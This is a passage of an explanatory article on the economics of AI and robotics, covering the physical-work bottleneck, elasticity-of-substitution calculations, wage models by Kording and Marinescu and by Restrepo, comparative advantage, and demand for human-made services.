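Commercially successful robots usually do narrow jobs in places that suit them. Imas gives the examples of driverless trucks, which carry goods on a limited set of routes, and "dark warehouses", which are designed from the start for machines. Developers hope to make robots more adaptable with robot foundation models, large AI models that learn from many kinds of robot and turn camera images and instructions into movements. If these models work, they could also reduce the cost of programming a robot and fitting it into a workplace, which is still large compared with the cost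 of the machine itself. Similarly, connecting an AI agent to a firm's old systems can cost more than the agent.

Robot prices have also fallen much more slowly than AI prices. By Kording and Marinescu's figures, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, so the price halved roughly every 13 years. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months.

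### The physical bottleneck

Kording and Marinescu argue that cheap AI can raise output only so far while physical work stays scarce, a limit they call intelligence saturation. Marinescu told PhillyVoice that "there's only so far you can go" (*AI tools fail at most real-world jobs*, 2026). For example, a restaurant with perfect recipes, bookings and accounts still needs somebody to cook.

A simple version of the argument takes output to be the harmonic mean of cognitive work, C, and physical work, P:

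output = 2CP ÷ (C + P).

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. If AI increases cognitive work tenfold while the other input stays at 1, output rises to 20 ÷ 11, or about 1.82. A thousandfold increase raises it to about 1.998, and output stays below 2 however much cognitive work increases.

That limit depends on how easily cognitive work can take the place of physical work, as when a video call replaces a business trip. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. With equal weights on the two kinds of work, the general formula is

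output = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The harmonic mean is the case where σ = 0.5. The table shows the results for other values.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work | The same, if robots double physical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 512 | 1,024 |
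| 1.33 | 3.72 | No limit | No limit |

Kording and Marinescu set this elasticity at 0.6 in their main analysis and also try 0.5, 0.9 and 1.33. Nobody has measured it directly, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily machines replace labour in US manufacturing. At 0.9 the limit is too high to matter in practice, and at 1 or above there is none. But even at 1.33, ten times as much cognitive work less than quadruples output, so the physical bottleneck can slow growth without stopping it.

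The last column shows why robots matter so much to the argument. In the cases with a limit, output grows at the same rate as physical work once cognitive work is unlimited. If robots and people did 3% more physical work each year, the economy would grow by 3% a year. If robots could build more robots and the amount of physical work doubled every year, output would also double every year until materials or energy ran short.

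Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applies the same reasoning to every task in the economy, including mental ones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers have become about 100 million times as powerful since the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Jones calculates that an infinite amount of software would make the US only 2% richer, because software makes up 2% of the economy.

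Conversable Economist (2026) reports another of Jones's examples, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%. The two examples seem to assume different elasticities. The software result fits the harmonic mean, which would give a gain of 100% when AI replaces half of all inputs. A gain of 19% requires an elasticity of about 0.2, far below Kording and Marinescu's estimate. The bottleneck argument is a good reason to expect less growth than AI's progress alone would suggest, but we can't yet use it to estimate how much less.

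### Wages while physical work still needs people

If AI took over office work and robots lagged behind, many office workers would look for physical jobs, such as building and caring. The added competition would push down wages in those jobs, but cheap design, planning and diagnosis would also make each worker more productive, which would raise wages.

In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as automation nears completion. They chose two of the model's parameters to illustrate this pattern, so it is a possibility rather than a forecast. The simulation holds the amount of AI and machinery fixed. When they let the amount of AI double every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling. Wages do worst when virtual services can easily replace physical ones, because former office workers then move into jobs that also face competition from AI.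 Output still grows most in this case.

In the main version of the model, automation can lower wages only if a growing share of people work in physical jobs. Marinescu, who Buerkli notes is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, said in January 2026 that there was little evidence of such a shift. In the ADP payroll data, young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI and grew in others, which could be an early sign of this shift.

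### The case for full replacement

The bottleneck argument assumes that machines will remain unable to do some essential work. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, and predicts that general-purpose robots will make this happen.

New jobs have always replaced those lost to machines, but people got them because each earlier machine could do only a few things, as a loom could weave but not keep accounts. An AI that learned on the job as well as a person could learn the new jobs too, so people would lose that advantage however many new kinds of work appeared.

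Such an AI would also need to learn each job only once. A hospital that needs 100 more nurses has to find 100 people who have each trained for years, but if one robot learned the job, its developer could copy the skill to all the others. If training an AI for an occupation cost $1 billion, that would be $1,000 per copy for an occupation with a million workers, and $100,000 per copy for one with 10,000. Even in the smaller occupation, the training could pay for itself within a few years.

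The obstacles AI faces today have also been shrinking fast, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows. If progress continues at its recent pace, models should handle the great majority of MIT FutureTech's text tasks by 2029. Even Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI is as likely as not to learn on the job by 2032. Researchers are working on each of the remaining weaknesses, including memory, computer use and reliability. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies will aim their research at the bottlenecks because removing them would be most profitable.

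AI could do much of that research itself. In the faster of Jones's two scenarios, AI first automates most programming and then most other mental work, including research. Billions of virtual research assistants then invent better chips and robots, and the robots automate physical work. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 make the research step more plausible than it was a year earlier. On this view, human labour is safe only if some obstacle is permanent, and all the known obstacles look like engineering problems.

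### How fast could it happen?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. The model also has weak links, so even if every task but one were free and unlimited, output could not exceed the amount of that last task.

They first looked at the past and found that most productivity growth came from giving machines new tasks. If American firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Better machines for the same tasks would have helped little, because the tasks people still did would have limited growth.

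In simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates depend on uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". Coey points out that the model has no digital workers and no specific way for AI to improve itself. The model also relies on data from decades in which no machine could learn a new job by itself. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the model's fastest scenario, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

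Jones doesn't rule out that AI could eventually do everything. He notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the robot car races of 2005, but argues that a change can be enormous even if it takes 30 years instead of five. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

The case for full replacement is stronger for computer work than for physical work. A developer can copy software in seconds, but somebody has to build, power and repair every robot. A robot that learns by trial and error also needs time for each attempt and may break things. AI has improved fastest where its answers are easy to check, so the remaining obstacles may take longer to overcome than the earlier ones. These are reasons to expect a delay, but an argument that human work will last has to hold even if machines can do every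 task.

### If computers can do all the essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Producing energy would be an obvious bottleneck, while live theatre would probably be supplementary. As computing power expands, it takes over all bottleneck work. People may still do some supplementary work, but growth no longer depends on their labour.

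As in David Autor's slides, wages then settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose one unit of computing power could reproduce everything people do, and the economy has 99 units. People's work adds the equivalent of one more unit, so they earn 1% of all income. If computing power grows to 999 units, their share falls to 0.1%, but their wages stay the same.

In Restrepo's model, wages could be higher or lower than today's, depending on how much computing power the work would take, but they do not fall to zero. Workers no longer gain from growth, however, and almost all income goes to whoever owns the computers. In Kording and Marinescu's model, more AI raises the wages of physical workers because the economy still needs them, whereas in Restrepo's it does not. The two models' wage predictions differ largely because the models differ on whether any essential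 work will continue to need people.

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up once computing power is abundant. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining general AI by its economic effects, which makes his predictions easier to debate. While computing power is still scarce, workers could do much better than they eventually would in his model.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

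People often argue that human work will survive because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument using the common comparison of people to ants. Even an AI that far surpassed us would have an opportunity cost, because doing one thing would keep it from doing another, so it might gain by leaving some work to us.

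Suppose that in one hour an AI system can either do $1,000 worth of engineering design or process 50 insurance claims. A clerk can process five claims an hour and can't design anything. If there are too few AI systems to do all the work, each hour one spends on claims means giving up $1,000 of design work, or $20 per claim. By processing five claims, the clerk saves $100 worth of the AI's time, so an employer could pay the clerk up to $100 an hour, even though the AI processes claims ten times as fast.

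Now suppose companies can add as many AI systems as they like for $50 an hour each. They will keep adding them until an extra hour of design work is worth only $50. Processing a claim with AI then costs $1, and the clerk's hour is worth at most $5. The clerk still has a comparative advantage in claims and can still find work, but at a wage below the legal minimum in most rich countries.

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. High wages also require AI capacity to remain scarce relative to its valuable uses. If the price of a given AI task halves every six months, a wage tied to that price would fall by 98% in three years. The wage could avoid falling only if other uses of AI capacity became more valuable just as quickly. A shortage of chips or electricity could keep wages high for a while, especially in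 physical jobs where a robot would be expensive.

Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. If the owners of machines bid up the price of land and energy, the same wage would buy less housing and heating.

### Will people pay for a human?

A shortage of computing power protects workers only while the shortage lasts, but customers might always want some things to come from a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that spending will move to a "relational sector", where the human element is part of what people are buying, as in teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, crafts and live performance. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and, according to *What remains scarce after AGI?*, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

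The argument starts from past changes in spending. Silicon Continent recounts that 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, because farms became more productive and richer people spent a smaller share of their income on food. Velikov notes in *What Will Be Scarce?* that rising incomes have mattered about three times as much as changing prices in such shifts. If AI makes most goods cheap and people richer, they should again spend more on something else.

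Imas thinks people will spend much of it on things that others want and can't have. In experiments with Kristóf Madarász of the London School of Economics, people learned that a randomly chosen group would not be allowed to buy a product. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* reports that they were then willing to pay roughly twice as much for it. Chicago Booth, Imas's business school, puts the premium at 50% or more. The desire to have what others lack may never be satisfied, since it depends on comparison.

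Imas's experiment with Graelin Mandel tested whether exclusivity also raises the value of things that machines make. According to Buteau's notes on Imas's ideas, people bid 44% more for a work of art when it was exclusive, if a person had made it. The increase was about half as large if a machine had made it, probably because people think a machine could always make another one.

The experiments show that people can value exclusive goods more when a human made them. They are weaker evidence about most of the jobs on Imas's list. Exclusivity isn't why patients value a nurse, and many might choose a machine that was more accurate, always available and much cheaper. Customers may also want a person for only part of a service, such as the conversation with a therapist but not the notes and billing.

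Even so, a modest preference for human workers could support high wages in a rich economy. If customers spent 10% of GDP on services performed by people, and workers received all of it, then in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States, 160 million workers would each receive about $19,000 a year. If AI made the economy five times as large and the share stayed at 10%, each would receive about $94,000.

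This conflicts with Restrepo's prediction that labour's share of income falls towards zero. His result holds if people spend a shrinking fraction of their growing income on human work, but not if that fraction stays the same. The experiments can't show which will happen, because they measured what people would pay for single items at today's incomes. The outcome would also depend on how income was distributed. If a few owners of computing power received most of it, much human work might consist of serving them.

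Luis Garicano thinks the relational sector is only part of the answer, and asks what would happen to the many office workers and managers who are neither carers nor craftspeople. In his July 2026 talk for Markus' Academy, he predicted that AI would take over jobs made up of simple, easily checked tasks, but that these would remain only a few percent of all jobs. He expected most people to stay in jobs that combine mental work with physical or social tasks. This is plausible while separating those tasks is costly, but the combination would offer workers little protection if one machine could do all of it. Jobs that require a person with authority and legal liability could last longer, though there might be few of them.

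People could also keep their jobs but enjoy them less. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) models workers who value knowing that the result depends on them. Once a machine could credibly do the same work, they lose some of that satisfaction, even if the firm never buys the machine. Employers may then have to pay them more to stay, which makes buying the machine more attractive. An AI company can therefore increase demand for its product just by publicly demonstrating what the product can do.
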